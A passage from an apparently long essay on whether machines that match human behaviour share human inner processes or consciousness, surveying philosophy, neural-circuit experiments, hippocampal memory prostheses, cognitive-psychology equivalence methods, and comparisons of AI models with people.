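- If a chat program sends the same replies to two monitors, a behaviourist may have to say that there are now two conscious subjects.

Some of these objections apply only to simple forms of behaviourism. A dreamer is disposed to describe the dream if woken, and Pelczar's theory considers signals at the surface of the brain, which a locked-in patient still has. Magnetic stimulation also changes what a person is disposed to say. The objection about testing is harder to avoid, because a theory based entirely on input-output behaviour can use only that behaviour to make predictions. But an untestable theory might still be true, so this objection gives a reason not to rely on behaviourism without proving it false.

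Hoel claims only that lookup tables have "minimal potential for consciousness". He means that few theories could apply to them, and he leaves open whether this can be turned into a probability. The number of applicable theories is a weak guide if one of them is correct. A well-supported theory that needed only input-output facts would count against his conclusion, as would a convincing account of how merely retrieving an answer could produce experience.

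He wants engineers to build AI systems that are as unlikely as possible to be conscious, and suggests making neural networks more like lookup tables while keeping their behaviour much the same. He thinks a network with a single hidden layer and no feedback is already quite close to a lookup table. If Pelczar is right, this plan would fail, because changing a network's internal process while keeping its input-output properties would not change any experience it has.

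### The case for biological material

All these theories allow that something other than living tissue could be conscious. Ned Block defended the opposite view in *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025). He distinguishes the computations a brain performs from the biological mechanisms that perform them, and argues that the mechanisms may be necessary for consciousness. In the brain, electrical signals trigger the release of chemicals, which produce new electrical signals. A computer might perform the same computations without any such process.

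Judging consciousness by shared computations can favour different candidates than judging it by shared biological mechanisms. An AI system may share many more of our computations than a simple animal does, even though only the animal shares our biological mechanisms. Block argues that researchers cannot simply assume that the computations are what matters.

The systems that we are sure are conscious share the electrochemical signals Block emphasises, but they also consist of living cells, contain carbon and have an evolutionary history. We cannot tell from these shared features alone which of them matter. Block's view is also hard to test, for the same reason that integrated information theory is. If a silicon part replaced a neuron and did everything the neuron had done for the rest of the brain, the person would report the same experiences as before. Block could still say that the experiences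 had changed, but no report could confirm it.

The philosopher Rosa Cao also thinks that biology matters. As Pelczar explains, Block holds that biology contributes something to consciousness beyond its functions, while Cao holds that it matters because nothing else can perform those functions. Besides sending signals, neurons release chemicals that spread to cells they aren't connected to, and they strengthen, weaken and rebuild their connections. A chip that only reproduced a neuron's firing would leave most of this out.

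Cao's view is compatible with Chalmers's principle. Chalmers says that if silicon cannot do what a neuron does, then no silicon system has the same organisation as a brain, and the principle doesn't apply. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is consistent with only neurons and similar cells having the organisation that consciousness requires. Engineers can therefore help resolve the disagreement by trying to build replacements for neurons, which can show which of a neuron's functions another material can perform.

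Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher known for his work on octopus minds, takes a position close to Block's without fully committing to it. He emphasises the large-scale electrical rhythms of nervous systems, which a computer can represent in numbers without having them. The argument is persuasive if the rhythms contribute to experience directly, but if they matter only because they help groups of neurons coordinate, something else might coordinate them instead.

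Kanai and Ma ask those who think biology matters for consciousness to say what the material contributes. If another medium could fill its causal role, changing the medium should make no difference. If no other medium could, a simulation would fail by their own criterion. Cao's view fits this reply well. Block could answer that Kanai and Ma assume the contribution must be a role, which he denies.

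### Behaviour designed to resemble ours

Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that behaviour is weak evidence of consciousness in a machine designed to resemble conscious beings. They compare such a machine to a hoverfly. A wasp's yellow and black stripes are a good sign that it can sting, but many harmless hoverflies have evolved similar stripes, which deter birds that avoid wasps. Likewise, they argue, if a machine talks about its feelings because it copies the way people talk, its talk is weak evidence that it has any.

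The argument would not apply to aliens that had evolved independently. If they talked about their experiences, we could not explain their talk as an imitation of ours. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore treat behaviour as better evidence of consciousness in aliens than in robots, even if the two behave alike.

A machine built to match one person's outputs is a clear case of imitation. Its reports of pain would match that person's whether or not it felt pain, because it was designed to match them. This makes the reports weaker evidence of pain, but the imitation is not evidence that the machine feels nothing. Biologists long regarded the viceroy butterfly as a harmless mimic of the foul-tasting monarch, until experiments using the butterflies' bodies without their patterned wings showed that birds find viceroys unpleasant too.

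## Experiments on nerve circuits and brain implants

Philosophers who imagine replacing neurons with chips usually assume that the chips would work. Biologists can test that assumption on a small scale. They have compared living circuits that produce similar rhythms by different mechanisms, and have connected devices to living tissue to do some of the neurons' work.

### Two crab neurons that take turns

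Animals produce many rhythmic movements with pairs of neurons that inhibit each other, so that one is silent while the other fires. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation* (2022), Morozova, Newstein and colleagues built such pairs from neurons that help control the Jonah crab's stomach.

The researchers connected living neurons through artificial synapses using a technique called the dynamic clamp. Electrodes measure each neuron's voltage, a computer calculates the current that a real synapse would produce, and the electrodes inject that current. The computer also supplied a second current, the H current, which switches on when inhibition lowers a neuron's voltage, then slowly raises the voltage again. These neurons are silent in isolation, but they fired in alternating bursts when coupled through the computer.

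Each neuron in this circuit inhibits its partner only while its own voltage is above a threshold, and activity can switch from one neuron to the other in two ways. In "release", the active neuron fatigues until its voltage falls below the threshold, which allows its partner to fire. In "escape", the inhibited neuron recovers until its voltage crosses the threshold, and it then shuts off the active one.

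The researchers could switch a pair from one mechanism to the other by changing only the threshold. Escape circuits had thresholds between −54 and −50 millivolts, near the bottom of the voltage wave, and release circuits had thresholds between −38 and −30, near the top. To compare pairs whose voltages differed, the researchers calculated a quotient:

quotient = (mean voltage − threshold) / mean voltage

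For example, if the mean voltage is −45 millivolts, a threshold of −52 gives a value of −0.16 and a threshold of −34 gives 0.24. Pairs with values below about −0.04 used escape, those with values above about 0.1 used release, and those in between used a mixture.

Morozova and colleagues then varied the strengths of the synapses and the H current in ten circuits of each kind. For a range of settings, the two kinds did not differ significantly in cycle speed, the size of the voltage swings, the number of spikes per burst or the spike rate within a burst. They did differ in duty cycle, the share of each cycle that a neuron spends firing, which averaged 19.5 per cent in escape and 42.4 per cent in release. With so few circuits, small differences in the other measures could have gone unnoticed.

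The experimenters concluded that it is "practically impossible" to identify an unknown mechanism from the spikes of an undisturbed circuit. Anyone who knew the two average duty cycles could often guess the mechanism correctly, but those averages come from circuits whose mechanism the experimenters had set. A biologist recording spikes from an unfamiliar circuit would have no such averages for comparison.

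### Heat and hormones

The two mechanisms were much easier to tell apart when the researchers disturbed the circuits.

| Disturbance | Escape circuits | Release circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the strength of the synapses or the H current | Rhythm continues only if the two strengths stay closely matched | Rhythm continues over a wide range |
| Warming from 10°C to 20°C, with artificial currents that ignore temperature | Rhythm stays steady | Rhythm stops in 9 of 15 circuits |
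| The same warming, with artificial currents that grow stronger and faster | Rhythm continues but speeds up greatly | Rhythm continues at about the same speed |
| Adding a current that several natural hormones and transmitters trigger | Speed does not change | Rhythm slows and its voltage swings grow much larger |

Warming made the neurons' resting voltage more negative and shrank their spikes from about 18 millivolts to 12. In a release circuit, mainly the spikes cross the high threshold, so smaller spikes inhibit the partner less. The partner then builds up less H current, and the alternation can stop. The hormone-like current counteracted this and restarted the rhythm in all four overheated release circuits in which the researchers tried it.

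Which mechanism is sturdier depends on the disturbance. Release circuits tolerated changes in connection strength better, and they kept working when warmed once the artificial currents responded to temperature as natural currents typically do. Escape circuits usually tolerated heat, but they often failed if their two neurons were very different.

The crab's natural circuits also differ in this way. Morozova and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which stimulating a certain neuron and applying a certain peptide produced similar stomach rhythms, although different neurons took part. A hormone slowed one rhythm and sped up the other. A rise of only 3°C stopped the rhythm produced by stimulating the neuron, but a similar rhythm triggered by a different nerve pathway continued from 7°C to 25°C. Morozova and colleagues propose that some of these rhythms work by release and others by escape,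 but nobody had yet confirmed this.

Whether escape and release circuits count as behaviourally equivalent therefore depends on the range of inputs. The researchers chose 10°C to 20°C because Jonah crabs meet those temperatures in the wild, so warming is part of a crab's ordinary life. People keep their brains at a steadier temperature, but they run fevers, drink alcohol and take medicines. A machine that matched a person's answers only when the person was sober and well would not match them over a whole life, even if nobody ever tampered with its parts.

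### Many settings for one rhythm

A computer study had already suggested that very different settings can produce the same rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of another stomach circuit, the pyloric circuit of crabs and lobsters. The versions differed in the strengths of their synapses and the electrical properties of their cells. About 450,000 of them, roughly 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals, and some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms despite widely different settings.

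A simulation cannot show that real animals use all these solutions, but Morozova and colleagues cite many measurements in which neurons of the same type differed considerably between animals. The successful versions in the simulation still had the same three cells and the same basic plan, so they are more alike than the two odd-or-even devices, the flipper, which stored one bit, and the reader, which stored a whole table. The difference between escape and release also comes from a single setting, but that setting changes which of the two neurons ends each burst.

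A medical case from France is sometimes cited as evidence that a whole human brain can vary as freely. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (2007), by Lionel Feuillet, Henry Dufour and Jean Pelletier, describes a 44-year-old civil servant with an IQ of 75, married with two children, who went to hospital because of mild weakness in his left leg. He had been treated as a baby for hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Scans showed that the fluid-filled spaces had become enormous and that the brain tissue formed a thin layer against the skull.

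The case is good evidence that someone with a very unusually shaped brain can hold a job and raise a family, but it is weak evidence about internal processes. A scan shows where tissue is, not how many neurons there are or how they connect, and slow pressure since infancy may have displaced and compressed tissue as well as destroying it. The surviving circuits may have worked in much the usual way. No one showed that the man's behaviour matched that of a person with an ordinary brain, either. His IQ of 75 was lower than that of about 95 per cent of people, and people who have jobs and families behave in many different ways.

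### An electronic neuron among living ones

The crab experiments used artificial connections between living neurons, but other researchers have built artificial neurons. Vassanelli and Mahmud (2016), in *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, regard the dynamic clamp as the first fundamental step towards hybrids of living and artificial neurons, because it lets the two influence each other.

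*Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000), by Attila Szücs, Pablo Varona and colleagues, describes an electronic neuron that reproduced the firing patterns of neurons in the lobster's pyloric circuit. The researchers connected it in both directions to living neurons from that circuit. The living neurons had lost their normal rhythm, and adding the electronic neuron restored it. The result depended on the strength and sign of the connection, which the researchers could adjust.

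The rhythm also returned when the electronic neuron was set to fire irregularly on its own, so the regular rhythm came from the interaction between the device and the living cells, not from a regular pulse supplied by the device. Copying a neuron's electrical behaviour was enough to restore the rhythm. The device had no membrane and no ion channels, the pores through which real neurons pass current, and instead solved a few equations that produce realistic bursts.

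However, the researchers judged the device only by whether it restored one rhythm, and the missing neuron would have done much more in a living lobster. Neurons in this circuit also respond to hormones, for which the device had no receptors. The device would have failed a test like the one that distinguished the two stomach rhythms in crabs.

The dynamic clamp also needs an electrode inside each neuron, which Vassanelli and Mahmud point out makes it unsuitable for large networks or long periods. In 2016 they judged that precise two-way connections to hundreds or thousands of neurons were not yet possible.

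### Predicting one brain region from another

Researchers at the University of Southern California and Wake Forest have developed a device for the hippocampus. Signals that will become long-term memories pass through a region called CA3 and then through another called CA1. The device records the firing of some CA3 neurons, predicts how CA1 neurons should fire in response, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern. If the connection between the two regions were damaged, the device might carry the signals instead.

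Song, Harway and colleagues (2014), in *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, try to copy the input-output behaviour of the hippocampus without knowing its internal process. They say it is still largely unclear how the hippocampus transforms signals. Their model uses a Volterra series, the kind of formula behind Wiener's method, to turn the last two seconds of CA3 spikes into a single number for each CA1 neuron. It then adds random noise and the after-effects of that neuron's own recent spikes. If the total reaches a threshold, the model predicts a spike.

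Song and colleagues kept the number of unknowns manageable by including interactions between successive spikes from the same CA3 neuron but not between spikes from different neurons. Their model adds the effects of different neurons. Ignoring noise, it therefore cannot represent a CA1 neuron that performs the odd-or-even task with two digits, firing only when exactly one of two CA3 neurons has fired. If either CA3 neuron is enough to reach the threshold, both together will exceed it.

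Song and colleagues tested the model on recordings from two rats. In each trial, a rat pressed a lever on its left or right, waited, and then had to press the opposite one. The researchers used a second program to try to identify, from the firing in CA1, which lever the rat had pressed first. They ran it once on the real firing and once on the firing that the model had predicted from CA3.

| Firing given to the program | First rat | Second rat |
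|---|---|---|
| Real CA1 firing | 100% correct | 91.3% correct |
| CA1 firing predicted from CA3 | 91% correct | 87.5% correct |

The program used the same settings for real and predicted firing, so the model had preserved the information about the lever in much the same form as the real neurons. That is better evidence of a match than a correct guess from a newly trained program. But the test covered only one fact with two possible values, so the model could do well on it while losing nearly everything else that CA1 normally passes on. The test also used only recordings and did not feed the predictions back into the rats' brains.

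### From rats to patients

The team had already tried the stimulation in living rats. In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (2011), Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that patterns from the model improved performance on the lever task and helped restore it when a drug had disrupted signalling in the hippocampus.

In a follow-up study, *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013), Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues took firing patterns from trained "donor" rats and delivered them to "recipient" rats that had no experience of the task's delays. The recipients' performance improved. A pattern can therefore help an animal even if the animal's own CA1 would not have produced it, so improved performance in these experiments does not prove that the device has copied the part of the brain it assists.

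The team also worked with monkeys. In 2015, *Distributed encoding of spatial and object categories in primate hippocampal microcircuits* reported that stimulation based on the model could improve the encoding of both the position of an image and features of the object in it.

The first human trial followed in 2018. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues tested people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. While a patient looked at an image to be remembered, the model predicted CA1 activity from the patient's CA3 activity, and the electrodes delivered the predicted pattern. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reported that short-term memory improved by 35 to 37 per cent over baseline.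 Random stimulation did not help, which suggests that the improvement depended on the pattern of stimulation.

The trial tested whether the device was useful, not whether it could replace part of the brain. The patients' own connections between CA3 and CA1 remained in place, so CA1 received the device's signals in addition to the natural ones. An exact replacement would also have left the patients' memory unchanged. If a patient recognises many more images with the device than without it, the device has changed the patient's input-output behaviour.

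Cutsuridis (2019), in *Memory Prosthesis*, criticised the design used in the animal work. The team had fitted the model to well-trained animals doing a single task, and the model could not learn from experience. Cutsuridis also objected that it was "completely blind" to the computations that CA3 performs. That is hardly a fault when the question is whether a device must share the internal process, because a device that worked well without modelling those computations would show that it need not. The lack of learning is more serious because connections in a real hippocampus change with use, so its response to the same signal may be different next month. A device that always responds the same way fails to match the hippocampus even in its outputs. The group had begun to add a learning rule, but Cutsuridis considered it far too simple.

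### Stimulation with fixed patterns

The group's next approach was further from replacement. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) recorded hippocampal activity in 14 patients with epilepsy while they viewed images of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each category, they computed a pattern from the patient's own activity and removed whatever it shared with the patterns for the other categories.

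In a later session the patient saw new images, and on some trials the electrodes delivered one of the five stored patterns for four seconds. About 15 to 75 minutes later, the patient rated how familiar each image looked.

The 2018 device calculated its output from the patient's current CA3 activity. The 2024 device did not use CA3 activity during stimulation. It was in effect a lookup table with five entries, and a script written by the experimenters determined which pattern it sent. The pulses would have been the same whatever the patient's brain was doing. The study therefore tested whether stored patterns can influence memory, not whether a running model can substitute for living tissue.

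Roeder and colleagues compared stimulated and unstimulated trials for each combination of patient and category. They report in their abstract that performance changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations, but the counts in their results give 20.9 per cent.

| Pattern delivered | Combinations tested | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the same category as the image | 67 | 9 | 5 |
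| For a different category | 67 | 7 | 9 |

If the patterns had carried memories of particular categories, the wrong pattern should have helped much less often than the right one. The difference between nine improvements and seven is too small to show this. Roeder and colleagues accept that the patterns were less category-specific than intended, and suggest that images from different categories may have shared features such as colour.

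All nine improvements with the matching pattern were in the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. These patients also had two declines with the matching pattern, and equal numbers of improvements and declines with the mismatched ones. This is the study's most encouraging result, but the numbers are very small. A patient typically had only six or seven trials with the matching pattern for each category. Roeder and colleagues estimate that their tests had about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination, and explain that patients could not have sat through enough trials to raise this much. They also leave open whether the stimulation wrote a memory code into the hippocampus or strengthened one already there.

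Reviews published in 2026 still describe the evidence as preliminary. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, note that researchers had tested the live model in only eight patients, and say that the effect has yet to be established in larger groups, other tasks and other parts of the brain. They contrast the model with continuous high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus, which ignores the patient's own activity and often makes memory worse. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) calls current work on memory implants "still largely exploratory" because scientists do not fully understand how human memory works.

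In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (2022), some members of the group set themselves a stricter goal, writing that a true prosthesis must replace the output of the hippocampus and related regions as well as bypass the damage. A direct test would disconnect a healthy region, put the device in its place and check whether behaviour stayed the same across many tasks. Doing this to a healthy person would be unethical, so evidence from people will have to come from patients whose tissue is already damaged, and nobody can know exactly how that tissue would have responded when healthy.

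### From one part to a whole person

In Chalmers's thought experiment, a person's whole brain is replaced part by part with devices. The person's behaviour would not change if every device affected its neighbours exactly as the original part would have, whatever signals and chemicals they sent it.

Real copies are approximate, and errors can accumulate. In the first rat in the study by Song and colleagues, the predicted firing revealed the correct lever 91 per cent of the time. If a yes-or-no signal passed through ten devices in a row, and each independently had a 9 per cent chance of reversing it, the final signal would be right only about 57 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. The parallel pathways and feedback in a real brain might correct many such errors or might spread them, and tests of a single part cannot show which would happen.

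A living brain may also compensate for a poor copy. Brent Roeder, the lead researcher on the 2024 study, says in Physics World's *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory* that most devices of this kind have relied on the brain to work out how to handle their signals, whereas his team is trying to match what the brain already does. When a patient does well with an implant, the surrounding tissue may therefore be partly responsible, and each further replacement would leave less living tissue to adapt.

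Present devices also work at a far smaller scale than the brain tissue they would have to replace. The recordings from the two rats covered 26 and 43 neurons in CA3, a region that contains hundreds of thousands. The stimulator in the 2024 study had at most 16 channels.

Complete success with this approach would show that the inside of each brain region can change without affecting behaviour. It would not show that a machine with no such regions, such as a single neural network trained on a person's conversation, could behave like the person.

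## Experiments that compare machines with people

For most of psychology's history, researchers could study thinking only through behaviour. The methods they developed to infer how people remember and choose can also test whether a machine works in the same way. More recent experiments measure how closely machines match people's outputs.

### The same answers and the same steps

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a model can match a person. The model is weakly equivalent to the person if it gives the same answers to the same questions, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same procedure. Buller defines strong equivalence more exactly in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two weakly equivalent procedures are strongly equivalent if every intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and corresponding states occur in the same order.

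Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It may be calculating

(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n

or it may be calculating the same product and then adding 2n − n. Both procedures give 727 for the input 7, and they agree for every other number, but only the second passes through a state in which the computer holds 2n. Flanagan was willing to accept both as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that they make incompatible claims about what happens between input and output, so at most one is true.

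Another reason Fodor wanted more than matching answers is that a theory can fit all the data without explaining anything. The psychologist Christopher Green gives the example of a theory that people answer questions by using a question-answering function, which maps each question to its answer.

To learn what procedure a person uses, psychologists record other outputs besides the answers. Pylyshyn suggested ranking problems by how long people take to solve them or how often they get them wrong, and comparing that ranking with the number of steps a model needs for each problem. Researchers also ask people to think aloud.

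Response times can add evidence about how people reach their answers, as in a famous 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg. People saw a list of one to six digits, one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. Their response times rose in a straight line with the length of the list, which suggests that they compared the new digit with the remembered ones one at a time. The times did not depend on the digit's position in the list, so people apparently kept checking after they had found it. Buller uses this inefficient search to warn against assuming that the brain follows the simplest procedure that would work.

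Each of these extra outputs has limits as evidence:

- Errors can expose a poor copy, but a machine that matches a person's outputs exactly also makes the person's mistakes. Errors therefore cannot help to choose between two perfect copies.
- Spoken reports may be guesses. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people often failed to mention things that had demonstrably influenced them, and that people who had only read about the experiments gave the same explanations as those who took part. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that reports are more reliable for steps that need conscious attention. But even an honest report is coarse. Someone who notices that a rule of logic applies to a problem cannot say how they noticed it.
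- Response times measure steps only indirectly, because a procedure has no duration until something carries it out. Eight slow steps can take longer than ten fast ones.

Buller concludes that response times can help us choose between procedures only if each type of step corresponds to a single type of brain process. If the brain could carry out the same step differently on every occasion, we would have no reason to expect more steps to take more time. He therefore thinks psychologists have to study people's procedures and brains together.

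### Searching one at a time or all at once

Sternberg's straight line seemed to show that people search their memory serially, finishing one comparison before starting the next. Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that a parallel search, in which all the comparisons run at the same time, can produce the same line.

Suppose a comparison takes 40 milliseconds on average, and its chance of finishing in the next instant is the same however long it has been running. A person might check the whole list in any of three ways. The table gives the average time in milliseconds for each.

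| Length of list | Serial | Parallel, each comparison at full speed | Parallel, with shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 73 | 120 |
| 4 | 160 | 83 | 160 |

If every comparison runs at full speed, longer lists still take longer because the search has to wait for the slowest comparison. But the times level off as lists grow, a pattern that Sternberg's data ruled out. In the last column, the comparisons share a fixed capacity, so two run at half speed each, and when one finishes, the other speeds up. Search time then increases with list length in the same straight line as in the serial search.

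The agreement goes beyond averages. Let v be the full rate of 1/40 per millisecond, and take a list of two items, A and B. The serial search is equally likely to start with either. The probability density for finishing A at time t, and B after a further time s, is

½ × ve^(−vt) × ve^(−vs)

In the parallel search, comparisons A and B both start at rate v/2. The density for A finishing at time t while B is still running is (v/2)e^(−vt/2) × e^(−vt/2) = (v/2)e^(−vt). B then runs at the full rate v, and the density for it taking a further time s is ve^(−vs). The product of these two densities is the same as in the serial search, and by symmetry the same is true when B finishes first. The two searches therefore have the same distribution of response times, so no number of repetitions of Sternberg's experiment could distinguish them.

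The serial and parallel searches are not strongly equivalent, however, because only the serial search fixes at the start which item it will finish first. Townsend published results of this kind in the early 1970s, and by 1977 he and Dirk Vorberg had proved equivalence for wide classes of serial and parallel models. In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) still called the two "shockingly hard to tell apart".

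Townsend complained that psychologists kept treating straight lines as proof of serial search when better experiments were available. He did not conclude that the question has no answer. One method is to find two changes to a task that each slow a different subtask. Suppose each subtask normally takes 300 milliseconds and each change adds 100. The total times are as follows.

| Arrangement of the subtasks | Neither slowed | First slowed | Second slowed | Both slowed |
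|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 600 | 700 | 700 | 800 |
| Together, and the response waits for both | 300 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Together, and the response follows the first to finish | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 |

If the subtasks run one after the other, slowing both delays the response by the sum of the separate delays. If they run in parallel, the delay is less than that sum when the response waits for both subtasks, and more when it follows the first to finish. Real durations vary from trial to trial, but Townsend reports proofs that independent parallel systems keep the same pattern. The method assumes that each change slows only one subtask, and Townsend acknowledges that every such test needs assumptions. Psychologists can use this method to tell two mechanisms apart by disturbing them, as the biologists did when they warmed the crab neurons.

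### Pictures and descriptions

A dispute over mental imagery raised a more general doubt about inferring processes from behaviour. When someone imagines the letter R, the brain might store something like a picture or an abstract description of the letter's lines and angles. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no one could ever tell which from behaviour alone, because a theorist can make up for any change in the representation by changing the process that works on it.

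In Anderson's scheme, a theory has an encoding process E, which turns a stimulus into an internal state, a process T, which transforms that state, and a decoding process D, which turns the result into a response. Now take a rival form of representation, and let f convert each state of the first theory into a state of the second without losing any distinctions. The rival theory can then use these processes, each applied from right to left:

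E* = fE
T* = fTf⁻¹
D* = Df⁻¹

Running the second theory's steps in order gives D*T*E* = Df⁻¹fTf⁻¹fE. Each f⁻¹f cancels, leaving DTE, the original theory. Each step of the first theory has a matching step in the second, so the two also give the same response times if matching steps take the same time.

Anderson argued that pictorial and descriptive theories could both explain an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. A pictorial theory might store the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s and rotate the grid in small steps. A descriptive theory might list the letter's lines, where they join and the angle of its axis, and change the angle in small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer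 when the tilt is bigger. Anderson thought it was no more arbitrary to assume that the angle changes gradually than to assume that a picture turns gradually.

By Buller's definition, Anderson's two theories are strongly equivalent, since their states correspond one to one. Anderson's result therefore concerns only the form in which a mind stores each state, and behaviour could still reveal the sequence of steps. He sympathised with people who felt that the distinction then becomes almost meaningless. Townsend's searches are a bigger problem for inferring steps from behaviour, because they take different steps but produce the same times.

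Pylyshyn replied that the mind, like a computer, has a fixed set of basic operations, and that theorists need independent evidence for any operation they rely on instead of inventing whatever process they need. As a test, he proposed that a basic operation should not change with what a person knows or wants. If people rotated an imagined letter faster after hearing that it was made of balsa wood, for example, the speed would reflect their knowledge about objects, and slow rotation could not be a basic operation.

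This restriction helps, because a step that is basic in one theory may need many operations in its rival. But someone still has to discover what the basic operations are. Anderson expected that only physiological evidence could settle the form of representation. He also thought psychologists could do useful work without settling that question, since no theory of either kind came close to explaining all the existing results on imagery.

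### A model that predicts choices

A language model can now predict people's choices in a wide range of experiments. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, called Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did in nearly all the experiments. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story or the structure of a task.

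Centaur works from a transcript. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), which disputes that the model is as general as its makers claimed, describes the procedure as a loop. The model receives the instructions and gives a response, then receives the instructions together with that response and gives the next one. Every experiment has to be written out as text, so the model's input is much narrower than that of a person, who sees the flashing digits or tilted letters themselves.

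Critics have focused on what Centaur's predictions explain. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. The paper adds that such a model could probably predict any data with enough statistical regularity, even data that people didn't produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that comparing only outputs could give the same rating to a system that thinks and one that doesn't. It also objects that Centaur's makers assume functionalism without defending it.

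The critics are right that good prediction does not establish strong equivalence, since Townsend's two searches would get identical scores on a test of prediction. Centaur can still be useful to psychologists, because a specialised theory that predicts much worse than Centaur has evidently missed some regularity in what people do. The result is limited even as a match for behaviour, because predicting a person's next choice from their real earlier choices is easier than producing a whole sequence, in which each mistake affects what comes next.

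### Agreement on individual errors

Two systems can be right equally often and still make different mistakes. Researchers who compare image-recognition networks with people measure this with error consistency, a method that Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020. For each image, it records whether each of two observers was right or wrong, and then calculates

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

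Two participants agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong, and their expected agreement is the rate that chance would produce. Suppose a person and a network each get 80 out of 100 images right. By chance they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. If 12 of their 20 errors fall on the same images, they agree on 84 per cent, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 1 would mean that they always failed on the same images.

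*LAION-C* (2025), which tested networks and people on images chosen to be unlike the networks' training data, found error consistency values between 0.15 and 0.45. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a network that compares rotated shapes with 96 per cent accuracy, but its error consistency with two groups of people was only 0.01 and 0.08.

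Those last figures may overstate the difference between networks and people, because κ has a low ceiling when one observer is nearly perfect and the other is not. If a network gets 96 images out of 100 right and a person gets 80, κ cannot exceed about 0.29, even if the person also missed every image that the network missed. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes more generally that error consistency must approach zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) adds that a few trials can change the score considerably when the experiment is small, and recommends reporting confidence intervals. The gap between networks and people is also narrowing. The 2026 study brought networks closer to people with a low-pass filter, which blurs away an image's fine detail.

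A machine can also agree with each of two people more than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each miss 20 of the 100 images but share only four of those errors, so κ between them is 0. A network that misses those four images, plus half of each person's other errors, also makes 20 errors. It shares 12 with each person, so its κ with each is 0.5. A high average agreement with people may therefore mean that the network resembles a compromise between them rather than any one person.

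### Stimuli that a network cannot tell apart

Metamers are lights that contain different mixtures of wavelengths but look the same colour to people. In 2023 Jenelle Feather, Guillaume Leclerc, Aleksander Mądry and Josh McDermott made metamers for artificial neural networks. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises their work.

To make a metamer, the experimenter chooses an ordinary image and one layer of a network, and records how strongly each unit in that layer responds to the image. A computer then adjusts a second image until that image produces the same responses. If the responses match exactly, everything the network computes after that layer is the same for both images, so the network must classify them alike.

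People could recognise many of the images that Feather and colleagues made from early layers. Images made from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance at naming what the network recognised in them. The same happened with sounds, when people had to identify a spoken word from 793 possibilities. The researchers tried several changes to the networks' training. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to mislead it, did the most to reduce the difference between what people and networks recognised, but no method removed it.

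*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers generated from the late layers of single networks were still unrecognisable. But when one image had to match the responses of several networks at once, the result could be recognisable and look natural. Each network is apparently insensitive to some differences that affect other networks, and combining them removes many of these peculiarities.

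Metamers are good evidence that a network and a person process images differently, because they show which differences each system discards. They are much weaker evidence that the two respond differently to realistic images, since nobody comes across metamers in ordinary life and experimenters need access to the network's internals to make them. Like the forty-bit password, they are rare inputs that expose a difference almost no ordinary test would find.

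### Passing for a person

Turing's game tests open-ended conversation, which covers far more of human behaviour than naming pictures. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-player version with 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which they thought was the person.

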